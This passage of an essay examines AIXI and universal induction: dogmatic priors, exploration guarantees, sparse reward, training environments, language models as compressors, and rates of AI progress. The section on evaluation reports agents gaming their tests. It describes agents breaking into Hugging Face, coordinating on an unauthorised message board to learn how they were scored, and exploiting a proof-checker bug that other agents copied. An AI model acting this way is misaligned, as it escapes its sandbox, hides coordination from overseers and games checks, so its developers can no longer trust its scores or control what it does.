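If ε is 0.01, the agent starts out 99% sure that it lives in the punishing world. On a scale where the highest possible reward is 1, breaking the habit is then worth less than 0.01, so AIXI will keep the habit as long as it expects more reward than that from keeping it. While the habit lasts, the punishing world gives exactly the same predictions as the ordinary prior, so experience never changes the agent's 99% confidence.

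Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Suppose AIXI earns a point for every bit it predicts correctly, and its habit gets every third bit right. It would keep the habit and earn a third of the points, although guessing at random would earn half. An agent that considers only its next reward would do better here, because the threat of hell would not affect its choices.

The same paper undermines two standards by which AIXI had seemed to be the best agent. One is Pareto optimality, which an agent has if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. An earlier theorem says that AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter proved that every agent has it. For example, an agent that always does nothing is Pareto optimal. Any rival that behaves differently must do something at some point, and some computable environment gives full reward forever to agents that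 do nothing at that point and no reward to the others. The rival does worse than the idle agent in that environment.

The other standard is the Legg-Hutter measure, which depends on the reference computer in the same way. With some reference computers, an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum. An AIXI built with one reference computer can score close to the minimum when the measure uses another.

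AIXI is still the best agent by the weighted average that defines it, but someone has to choose the weights, and a bad choice makes that agent useless. Leike and Hutter therefore call AIXI a "relative theory" of intelligence. They show that it can have no guarantee like the one for prediction, where a poor reference computer adds at most a fixed number of errors. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice to matter little for very capable agents, but in these cases it matters a great deal.

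Leike and Hutter agree that such a strange computer is an unnatural choice, but it is difficult to find a rule that excludes it. One obvious rule would require it to be able to imitate an ordinary computer with a short program. With ε at 0.01, it meets that requirement with only seven extra bits. Requiring a short program for the reverse wouldn't exclude it either, because that program has to describe the strange computer's habit, and "do nothing" is a short description.

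The specification is therefore incomplete without a good prior, and the theory gives no method for finding one. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the practical remedy may be to train a system on as much data from interesting sources as possible, which is close to what developers of language models already do.

### Thompson sampling and its conditions

A partial repair is to make the agent act on less likely hypotheses now and then. Thompson sampling dates from 1933, when William Thompson proposed it for choosing between medical treatments. In the general version that Aslanides and colleagues describe, the agent repeats three steps:

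1. Pick one hypothesis about the environment at random, with a probability equal to its current weight.
2. Act as if that hypothesis were true, for long enough to collect most of the reward that the agent cares about.
3. Update all the weights with what happened.

An agent with the dogmatic prior above would draw a world other than the punishing one about 1% of the time, which gives it a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 draws and a 99% chance in 500. Some of the other worlds it draws will lead it to break the habit. If rewards then continue, the prediction of punishment was false, and the punishing world's weight falls to zero.

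Leike and other researchers proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that the expected reward of Thompson sampling converges to the best possible in very general sets of environments. The result applies only in the long run and requires the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses. Thompson sampling over all computable environments is also as incomputable as AIXI.

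The guarantee is also weak because it compares the agent with the best still possible from its current position. In hell every action earns no reward, so an agent there is already doing as well as it can. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can satisfy a closely related standard by walking into a trap.

Regret, a stricter measure, is the total reward the agent has lost compared with following the best policy from the start. For Thompson sampling, the average regret per cycle shrinks to zero if the environment is recoverable, meaning roughly that the agent can always make up for a mistake. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that this is impossible in general environments, because the agent can get stuck in a trap.

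More exploration brings stronger guarantees and more danger. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduces Inq, an agent that is more willing to explore when it expects to learn more. Inq has a stronger guarantee than any earlier agent if it plans only a limited distance ahead. But *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that agents with such guarantees have to keep trying everything, so every conceivable event, including the agent's destruction, eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about.

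Developers can avoid most of this danger by letting an agent practise where they can undo its mistakes. A chess program that loses can start a new game, and developers can restart a simulator whatever happens in it.

### Learning chess from wins alone

Restarting doesn't help much if the agent can't tell what it did wrong. Hutter considers an agent that learns chess with no feedback until the end of each game, when it finds out whether it won, lost or drew. This gives it at most log₂ 3 bits per game, or about 1.58, and only if all three results are equally common. A beginner who faces a perfect opponent nearly always loses and learns much less. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that the agent has to acquire 10,000 bits about the rules and good play:

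| Results | Information per game | Games needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Wins, losses and draws equally common | 1.58 bits | 6,300 |
| One win in 2, no draws | 1 bit | 10,000 |
| One win in 100 | 0.08 bits | 124,000 |
| One win in 1,000 | 0.011 bits | 880,000 |
| One win in a million | 0.00002 bits | 470 million |

Hutter thought that with sparse reward, even tic-tac-toe would take unrealistically long to learn. He suggested starting with simpler games, rewarding good moves along the way, and having a teacher show the agent good moves.

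DeepMind's AlphaZero later managed without any of these. It learned chess from final results alone, in 44 million games against itself. Its opponent was always about as good as it was, so the results stayed informative. It also started with the rules, which Hutter's agent would have to learn, and it had about 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. The training took nine hours, but at one hour per game it would have taken 5,000 years. Hutter was right that wins carry little information, but a fast enough simulator can make up for that.

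Pretraining also makes rewards less sparse, because a model that has read human work sometimes succeeds from the start. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models initially solved 15.6% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, it solved 71%. At a success rate of 15.6%, the result of each attempt carries about 0.6 bits of information on average, more than 50 times as much as the result of a game the agent wins once in a thousand tries.

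### Where current systems practise

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) that human data is approaching its limits and that agents will soon learn mostly from their own experience. They envisage agents that learn continuously for months or years, act in the world as well as in conversation, and receive rewards based on measurable results. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep.

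Their best evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by practising with a proof checker. The health assistant is a much harder case because changes in sleep may take weeks to appear and have many possible causes, and nobody can return the user to the same starting point to try something else.

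According to Genewein and colleagues, training on artificial reinforcement learning tasks and carefully selected data has begun to use as much computing as general pretraining, or more. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year.

Software tasks are especially cheap to produce. A program can introduce a fault into working code, and the code's existing tests will show whether an agent has repaired it. John Yang and colleagues used this method in SWE-smith (2025) to make about 50,000 tasks from 128 public software projects for about $1,400. The DeepSWE project (2025) trained an open model on 4,500 programming tasks, using 64 graphics processors for six days, which would cost about $18,000 at $2 per processor-hour. The model's score on a standard test of real software problems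 rose from 23% to 42%. DeepSeek used more than 1,800 artificial environments and 85,000 tasks to train its V3.2 model of December 2025, including web searches and trip planning as well as programming.

**Self-play** can teach skills that are useful outside the game. In SPIRAL (2025), Bo Liu and colleagues trained a small language model by having it play Kuhn poker against itself. Kuhn poker is the three-card game that the Monte Carlo version of AIXI took five million cycles to learn. The language model's results on mathematics tests improved by 8.6%, although the training contained no mathematics problems. This is probably because the model already knew some mathematics and the game strengthened habits such as working through cases.

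**Simulators** need not be hand-made. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) turns a written description into a world that a user or an agent can move around in, but the world stays consistent for only a few minutes. Danijar Hafner and colleagues built Dreamer 4 (2025), which learned a simulator of the video game Minecraft from recordings and then practised inside it. Without practising in the real game, it obtained diamonds there in less than 1% of attempts, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Recordings were enough partly because they included the players' actions and showed what the players had seen, unlike the hospital records with the missing blood tests.

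**Real-world use** provides feedback without a simulator. The company behind the programming tool Cursor reported in 2025 that its model for suggesting code handled more than 400 million requests a day. The model learned from whether programmers accepted its suggestions, and the company could release a new version and collect data on it within about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. Few jobs involve so many decisions that can be judged this quickly and where mistakes do so little harm.

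Most of these gains appear on tests that closely resemble the training tasks. Training an agent for a new kind of work may therefore require a new environment and a new way to score the work. This takes little effort for software, but when the work depends on private information or other people's reactions, building a realistic environment may take more effort than training the agent.

### Whether systems can form new concepts

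Practice might also be necessary for discovering ideas that nobody has written down. Genewein and colleagues discuss the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis by their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Current systems learn mostly from human writing, in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. The systems may be able to combine these concepts in new ways but not to form new ones from raw observations.

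Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a developer trains a modern model on as much text as is used today, but the text contains only science from before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to work out general relativity or quantum mechanics, since it would lack calculus, gravitation and electromagnetism. Silver and Sutton similarly write that a model trained on the thought of 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and that only interaction with the world can reveal where such ideas are wrong.

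The thought experiment is a weaker objection than it seems, because no single person with a pre-Newtonian education would have arrived at general relativity either. Discovering it took many generations of people with telescopes, clocks and laboratories. A fairer comparison would give a large group of AI systems the same instruments and plenty of time, which nobody has done.

Recent results rule out the strongest form of the hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. The refutation came with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026), and reported that a Claude model had found the core algorithm without human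 input. A system that can do this is not confined to ideas people have already had. But people had defined the problem, so the result leaves open whether a system could arrive at a concept like force from video and measurements.

The barrier matters little to whether a human-level machine is near, because the median person uses concepts that other people invented. Genewein and colleagues present it as an obstacle between human-level AI and something far beyond it, and they think that large groups of AI systems might get past the human level even if no single system did.

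### The lack of a test for general ability

An agent improves at whatever its score measures. A proof checker can test whether a proof is valid, but no test measures general ability, since the Legg-Hutter score is incomputable. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. Developers need a test that covers very different abilities, gives frequent and precise feedback, and still works when the system is better than the people judging it. Existing tests soon stop being useful because models score close to the maximum.

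Agents also find ways to score well without doing the work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test calculated their scores. Genewein and colleagues doubt that such incidents are isolated bugs. Designers build an automated scorer to check for the behaviour they expect, and an agent under enough pressure to improve will find other behaviour that scores well.

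One remedy is to generate tests automatically, for example by having one system set problems for another. Another is to reward progress on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery, but such results are rare, so the reward is sparse again. AI systems could also monitor each other. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents then warned their peers, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. They had no power to stop the cheating, so the experiment suggests a possible safeguard but doesn't show that it works.

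Up to the human level, evaluating a machine's work is hard mainly because human judgement is slow and expensive, which limits how much practice an agent can get. Employers already judge the work of accountants and engineers, imperfectly, and they can judge a machine's work in the same way, so a developer can still recognise a machine that is as good as the median person. Above that level, people may no longer be able to tell whether an answer is right.

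### Experiments that run in real time

Some feedback takes a long time to arrive, however fast the computer is. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI system might propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms very quickly, but confirming them depends on how fast chemicals react, how fast organisms grow and how long equipment takes to build. A farmer who gets one harvest a year can test a thousand fertilisers in one season by using a thousand fields. But if each season's tests depend on the last season's results, ten rounds still take ten years.

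Simulation can avoid the wait when the simulator is accurate enough. In 2016 Google researchers used up to 14 robot arms for about two months to collect 800,000 attempts at picking up objects. In 2019 OpenAI gave a robot hand about 13,000 years of simulated practice with a Rubik's Cube. The real hand solved the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time, partly because the simulator did not reproduce friction and contact exactly. Genewein and colleagues add that nobody can simulate new organisms or the weather precisely over long periods.

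Choosing experiments well also saves time. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the model GPT-5 had designed 36,000 reactions for a robotic laboratory and reduced the cost of producing a protein by 40%. The work took only six rounds because the laboratory could run thousands of reactions side by side. This approach suits reactions that finish within hours, but a drug trial that follows each patient for five years will take at least that long, even with a better design.

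Critics of the intelligence explosion have objected that a mind also needs a body and a culture. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen stressed the body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn stressed culture. Chalmers replied that if these are essential, "AI can simply build them in". Engineers could put the system in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems. They could also simulate a body and its surroundings along with the brain, which would take more computing power.

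This answers the claim that human-level AI is impossible, but the word "simply" understates the work. In his own conservative estimate for emulating a brain, Chalmers allowed until about 2100 to simulate individual cells and their connections, another century for the rest of the brain's structure, and "another century for embodiment and environmental interactions". That timeline fits his forecast of human-level AI within centuries, but it would be far too slow for a machine to count as near.

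Robots have since learned faster than that allowance suggests. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that practice on real tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry, with corrections from people, had roughly halved its robots' failures and more than doubled their speed on some of the hardest tasks. An agent can do much office work through a computer, without a body, and a language model has already learned a great deal of human culture from text. A machine could therefore match the median person at most cognitive tasks while robots were still learning simple physical ones.

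## Whether today's systems came from the theory or from engineering

Large language models have come closer than anything else to the standard of the median person, but developers do not use AIXI's equation to build them. A developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text, rewards it for useful behaviour and connects it to software tools. Several researchers who worked on the theory nevertheless regard such a model as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor. If they are right, the theory was an early step towards the machines people now use. Otherwise, developers reached those machines another way, and the difficulty of running AIXI on a real computer did not show how far away a working machine was.

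### Prediction as compression

The case for descent begins with the result from information theory that a good predictor can be used to compress files well. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method, arithmetic coding, with the word "AIXI". The encoder starts with the range from 0 to 1. The predictor gives the letter A a 45% chance of coming first, so the encoder keeps the part from 0 to 0.45. The predictor then gives I a 60% chance, so the encoder keeps 60% of that part, from 0.09 to 0.36. After four letters, the encoder sends a binary code for a number inside the remaining range. A decoder with the same predictor can retrace the steps and recover the word. The code takes seven bits, compared with 32 for four letters in an ordinary text file.

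Each symbol adds to the length of the code according to how surprising it was:

```
cost of a symbol in bits  ≈  −log₂ (probability the predictor gave it)
```

A letter with a predicted chance of 50% takes one bit to encode, and a letter with a predicted chance of 1% takes nearly seven. Pretraining adjusts a language model to make the total number of bits as small as possible, so it amounts to a search for a good compressor. This connects pretraining to the theory, which uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the best possible compression.

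Delétang and his co-authors, who included Hutter, tested whether models trained mainly on text had learned to compress other kinds of data. They took a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, and cut the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Their largest model was Chinchilla, which DeepMind built in 2022 with 70 billion parameters. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

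| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general purpose) | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| PNG (made for images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC (made for sound) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Network with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, counting the model's own size | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

(The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, which does not match its detailed results.)

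Chinchilla was trained on text, yet it compressed images and speech more than the tools made for them. Its parameters stayed fixed while it adapted to the patterns in each piece as it went along. The small network more than doubled the size of the same files, so predicting text well is not enough to give a network this ability.

The bottom row is a problem for calling Chinchilla an approximation of the theory, because Kolmogorov complexity counts the whole program, and Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes. A partial defence is to count the short program that trains the model instead of the parameters it produces, but decompressing a file would then mean repeating the training. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) looked for smaller networks that would beat standard compressors even with their own size included. They found some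 with up to 20 million parameters, but these did well only on the kinds of data they had trained on. The ability to compress many kinds of data seems to come with size, which Kolmogorov complexity penalises.

### Bayesian prediction without Bayes's rule

Suppose a developer trains a network to predict the flips of many coins. Half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the network is given only the flips. Of the sequences that begin with a head, 82% continue with another, so a network with the lowest possible prediction error must give heads an 82% chance at that point. Bayes's rule gives the same answer. After one head, there is a 90% chance that the coin favours heads, so the chance of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The network's prediction matches Bayes's rule, though nobody programmed the rule in, because the training data came from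 a mixture of sources and the best predictor for a mixture is the Bayesian one.

If the coins are replaced with randomly chosen programs, each weighted by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length, the best predictor is Solomonoff's. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to train neural networks to approximate it.

They began with sequences generated by random context trees, for which they could calculate the right predictions. Context tree weighting, the method inside the Monte Carlo version of AIXI, is the exact Bayesian predictor for these sequences. The largest transformers (the type of network behind nearly all language models) matched it almost perfectly on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. The transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, although the exact method works at any length. A network can evidently match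 the ideal predictor within its training range without having learned a procedure that works outside it.

For the universal case, Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote a programming language with seven instructions and ran random programs for up to 1,000 steps. They trained networks on about 64 million of the outputs. Since nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictions, they compared the networks with a loose limit on his method's error, calculated from the lengths of the programs that produced the data. All the networks had less error than this limit allowed, and the larger ones generally did best. The transformers also became slightly more accurate on a set of 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. The researchers say they can't guarantee that their networks are universal in the way Solomonoff's method is.

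Most random programs print nothing interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues got 137 times as many programs that did by choosing instructions with a simple statistical model, and they proved that a change of this kind leaves the ideal predictor universal. This matters for language models because it lets us think of human writing as a heavily skewed sample of what programs can produce. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* and call the argument "arguably the strongest justification" for pretraining that the theory offers. They add that the gap between the models and Solomonoff's predictor is still large and will never reach zero.

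### What an approximation loses

Solomonoff's guarantee covers every computable process. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much of it is left when a network only comes close to the ideal predictor. They measure the shortfall by η, the network's extra prediction loss in bits, averaged over the training mixture. In an environment that has a share w of the mixture, the network's total squared error can be as large as roughly:

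```
log₂(1/w)  +  η/w
```

The ideal predictor has only the first term. With an η of 0.01 bits, which is a very good approximation, the terms are:

| Share of the training mixture | Ideal predictor's term | Extra term for the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 40 | 10 billion |

For example, suppose a network predicts perfectly except after one particular opening, which occurs in one sequence in a million. After that opening, it guesses at random 10,000 times in a row. This raises the average loss over the training data by no more than 0.01 bits, so training puts little pressure on the network to correct the fault. But someone who works in the one environment where every sequence starts that way gets 10,000 useless predictions.

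These are worst cases, and Li and Teng also prove that the extra error, averaged over all environments according to their shares, is only about η. They think the contrast helps explain why models score so well on benchmarks but do badly on something unusual. Developers can respond by adding training data for rare but important subjects, which increases w. Still, AIXI is called general because of what it can do in every environment, and a trained network can do the same only in environments that its training data represent well.

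Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, go further and deny that minimising prediction error amounts to Solomonoff induction, though they accept that a language model may learn programs internally. They tested 26 models with up to 35 billion parameters on predicting sequences of digits, and compared them with a simple rule that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A Bayesian mixture that gives this rule a weight of 10% can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the rule, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128.

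Zenil and colleagues chose the weight of 10%, and a lower one would be reasonable for a model trained on text. Over 256 digits the three best models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture would if it gave the rule a weight between about 1 in 128 and 1 in 8,000. Other models kept falling further behind, which no mixture containing the rule at a fixed weight would do. So the comparison with Solomonoff holds fairly well for some models and poorly for others, at least among models smaller than the leading ones.

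### Adding decisions to a predictor

AIXI also has to choose actions, which it does by exhaustive search. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids this search by predicting its own actions. Besides its mixture of possible environments, it has a mixture of strategies that it might be following. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would collect if it took that action now and then behaved as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate and updates its prediction of its own behaviour. As its choices improve, so does the behaviour it predicts, which improves its next estimates. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to how people plan without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

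Catt and colleagues gave a proof that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. Kim and Lee object that the proof relies on unjustified assumptions, and they propose repairing it by having the agent occasionally act at random. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues (2025) address a different weakness, which is that AIXI's hypotheses leave out any world containing AIXI. Their agents can reason about a world that includes themselves and others of the same kind. This work makes the route from prediction to action more plausible, but it concerns ideal agents that nobody can run and doesn't show that any existing system has followed that route.

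Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer on chess positions from 10 million games, using evaluations from the chess program Stockfish. The 270-million-parameter network reached a rating of 2299 without looking ahead and solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles it had never seen, according to the compression review by Genewein and colleagues. Stockfish, which does look ahead, scored at least 2711. Training compressed much of Stockfish's search into the network, but Stockfish first had to do that search to evaluate the training positions.

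Models trained on text were much worse at acting than at explaining. In another DeepMind experiment, leading language models could describe perfect play in tic-tac-toe but failed to play that way, and giving them up to a million tokens of expert examples often made no difference. Agents have since become far more capable. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues mention a project in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They consider it an open question how far the tools and reinforcement learning behind such agents amount to the planning that AIXI calls for.

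### A description that fits everything

Hutter wrote in 2012, before large language models existed, that the theory lets researchers "regard existing approaches to AI as effective approximations" of it. The approaches of 2012 had little in common, and most of them did not lead to anything close to general intelligence. A description that fits all of them can't explain why one succeeded. AIXI has the highest average score by definition, so any program that improves at enough tasks moves closer to it, whether or not its designers used the theory. Such progress therefore doesn't show that the program came from the theory.

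The theory would matter more here if it had given engineers useful guidance in advance, and on one point it arguably did. In 2006 Hutter offered prize money for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, reasoning that the ultimate compressor would have to "understand" all human knowledge. Few people at the time expected that training on a vast amount of human writing would produce broadly capable machines, but it did. Hutter had the right objective, but his prize counts the size of the decompression program as well as the compressed file, which favours small programs and means a model like Chinchilla could never win.

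Engineers had also long had the objective of predicting text. In 1951, Shannon measured how well people could guess the next letter of an English text, and speech recognition researchers were predicting the next word by the 1970s. They lacked a network that kept improving as they made it larger, and the theory did not help them find one. It remains open how much of the design of current networks is "a historical accident", as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) puts it, and how much follows from the task of predicting language.

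*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw et al., 2026) does start from the theory. It derives a training objective for transformers from Kolmogorov complexity and tests it on an algorithmic task. The objective favoured a simple solution that worked well on new cases. The theory had again specified what to look for, but standard training methods could not find it from a random start.

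Hutter and Legg no longer claim that today's systems came mainly from the theory. *From AGI to ASI*, which they wrote with Genewein and colleagues, concedes that "arguably modern AI developments are not mainly driven by Universal AI theory". It says that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive, and compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a combustion engine. It also finds some support in the theory for the view that current methods could go very far, but calls the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". Hutter and Legg spent two decades on the theory and have good reason to credit it for modern AI, so their reluctance to do so is good evidence that it was not the main driver.

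### Sixty workers for fifty years

If engineering produced these systems, a forecaster needed to estimate how much engineering they would take and how fast it would go. Turing tried in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He guessed that a program would need about a billion binary digits to pass for a person in conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that about sixty people could do the job in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. That is 3,000 person-years of work, which a company with 3,000 engineers does in one year. Turing wanted a quicker method, and suggested building a simple machine and teaching it like a child.

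Developers ended up much closer to the second plan. Chinchilla's parameters contain about 1.1 trillion bits, and Turing's sixty workers would have needed some 51,000 years to write them by hand. Training sets the parameters automatically, so the human effort goes into chips, data and better training methods. Genewein and colleagues give growth rates for the past decade, except that hardware has kept its pace for six:

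| | Growth per year | Equivalent over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times | 58 times |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5 times | 9,500 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 59,000 times |
| All three combined | about 11 times | about 32 billion times |

They round the combined rate down to 10 times a year and stress that each figure is uncertain. The top two rows fit the growth in computing power for the largest training runs, which has been about fourfold a year, or a millionfold in a decade. Algorithmic efficiency is the reduction in computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, matching AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012, has taken about a third as much computing each year as the year before. Recent estimates of the efficiency gain for modern models are higher, about sixfold a year. The price of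 getting a given benchmark score from a finished model has fallen even faster, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in one study and 13 in another, although competition between companies accounts for some of that.

On these figures, better methods contributed 45% of the combined growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, and higher spending contributed more than twice as much as cheaper hardware. No one could have worked out any of these rates from Hutter's equation in 2000, when spending on this scale would have seemed absurd.

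Researchers disagree about whether better methods came from many small changes or from a few ideas. Genewein and colleagues, citing a survey of the field, think the gains come largely from small improvements that add up. Hans Gundlach and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier estimate put the total gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000 times. Gundlach's team tested the main innovations of that period in small models and added published estimates for the rest, but could account for less than 100 times. Most of the remainder they could explain came from the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, because the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run.

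Both views may be partly right, and neither gives a theory of general intelligence much of a role. Some small improvements save about 20% at any scale, while a design that scales better helps little in a small experiment and enormously in a large one. This makes progress hard to foresee. The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 were working on translation and could not have measured its eventual value on the computers they had.

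### The bitter lesson and its limit

Sutton generalized from this kind of history in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", arguing that over seventy years, methods that make use of growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He singled out two methods of the first kind, search and learning. Chess programs with deep search overtook programs modelled on how people understand the game, and in speech and vision, learning from data displaced hand-written rules. He called the lesson bitter because researchers had put so much of their own knowledge into the methods that lost.

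AIXI has no built-in knowledge of its surroundings and searches everything, so it looks like the purest possible case of the lesson, and it also shows the lesson's limits. Genewein and colleagues point out that giving brute-force search more computing power fails "in virtually all non-toy domains, including chess", and that breakthroughs came from making the search more efficient.

In a blind search like Levin's, doubling the computer's speed only lets it find programs one bit longer in the same time. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* explains that learning can shorten program descriptions by much more than one bit, because it gives short names to code that recurs in earlier solutions, much as a good training sequence does. Cutting a description from 60 bits to 30 makes the search a billion times faster. If computing power per dollar grew 1.5 times a year, getting the same speedup from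 hardware on the same budget would take 51 years.

The chess ratings in the compression review show how well learning and search work together. AlphaZero's network reached a rating of 1992 when it simply chose the move leading to the position it rated highest. With 400 simulated lines of play per move, it reached 2470. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, whereas a few hundred simulations are useful to AlphaZero only because its network has learned which moves are worth examining.

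This refutes the idea that a general method needs only faster hardware, because somebody first had to find learning methods that keep improving with more computing power. It doesn't refute Sutton, who counted learning among the methods that win. He was writing two years after the transformer, when one such method already existed.

### What the theory contributed

The theory's clearest practical effect was its influence on researchers. Looking back in 2012, Hutter complained that most AI researchers avoided even discussing intelligence. His work gave the few who disagreed a precise statement of their goal. Goertzel (2023) recalls in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that Legg took part in the discussions that led to the title of the 2005 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, which helped make the term common. In 2010 Legg co-founded DeepMind with general intelligence as its stated goal.

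Others followed a similar path. Veness, who led the work on the Monte Carlo version of AIXI, and David Silver, one of his co-authors, both went to DeepMind, where they co-wrote its 2015 paper on a neural network that learned to play dozens of Atari games. This was close to the result Hutter had hoped to see from a successor to their agent. Leike, who showed how badly AIXI can go wrong with an unlucky prior, was Hutter's doctoral student and later helped develop the technique of training AI systems on human preferences, which became a standard step in making chatbots. Hutter now works at DeepMind too.

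It is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway. Silver had already written his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning and Go, with Sutton as a supervisor, and would probably have built game-playing programs without hearing of AIXI. People could also take general intelligence seriously without knowing which approach to back. Goertzel, who has pursued it for decades, argued in 2023 that improving language models step by step was not a viable way to reach human level with realistic computing power. Legg is the strongest case for the theory's influence, because he wrote his thesis on it before co-founding DeepMind, which went on to train or employ many of the field's leading researchers. But a forecaster who read Hutter's paper in 2000 could not have known that one of Hutter's future students would start such a company.

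## How long other theories took to become machines, and how forecasts fared

A forecaster in 2000 could still have looked at how long earlier theories took to become machines. Some took only a few years, while others still have no machine after decades. Engineers ran steam engines for a century before anyone had a theory of them.

### Fission and the stored-program computer

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that uranium nuclei had split. Physicists then measured that each split nucleus released two or three neutrons, enough to split more nuclei. They needed graphite to slow the neutrons down, but traces of boron in commercial graphite absorbed too many of them, so manufacturers had to make purer graphite. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked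 about 45,000 graphite blocks in just over two weeks and started the first nuclear reactor on 2 December 1942, four years after Hahn and Strassmann's discovery.

Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but he didn't know which element could sustain one. The first reactor came nine years later, and five of those years passed before anyone found the mechanism, nuclear fission.

Turing described his universal machine in 1936, and engineers in Manchester first ran a program from electronic memory in June 1948. Each step of Turing's machine is simple enough for a few electrical switches to carry out, so the main thing missing was a fast memory. The engineers made one by storing 1,024 bits as spots of charge on a cathode-ray tube.

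The interval is much longer if it starts with Charles Babbage. In *2006*, a survey for the fiftieth anniversary of the term "AI", Schmidhuber (2007) credits Babbage with conceiving of a program-controlled computer in the 1840s, a century before Konrad Zuse completed a working one in 1941. Babbage had detailed designs but would have needed thousands of precise metal parts, whereas Zuse could use telephone relays. Schmidhuber also notes that Julius Lilienfeld patented the transistor in the 1920s, about twenty years before anyone built one that worked. Engineers first had to learn to make very pure crystals.

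### Shannon's codes, quantum computers and fusion power

In 1948 Shannon proved that every noisy channel, such as a crackling telephone line, has a maximum rate for sending messages. Below that rate, some code lets messages arrive with as few errors as the sender likes. His proof averages over random codes. If the average code is good, at least one good code must exist, but the proof gives no practical way to decode it. A receiver who compares a 1,000-bit signal with the encoded form of every possible 500-bit message needs about 3 × 10^150 comparisons.

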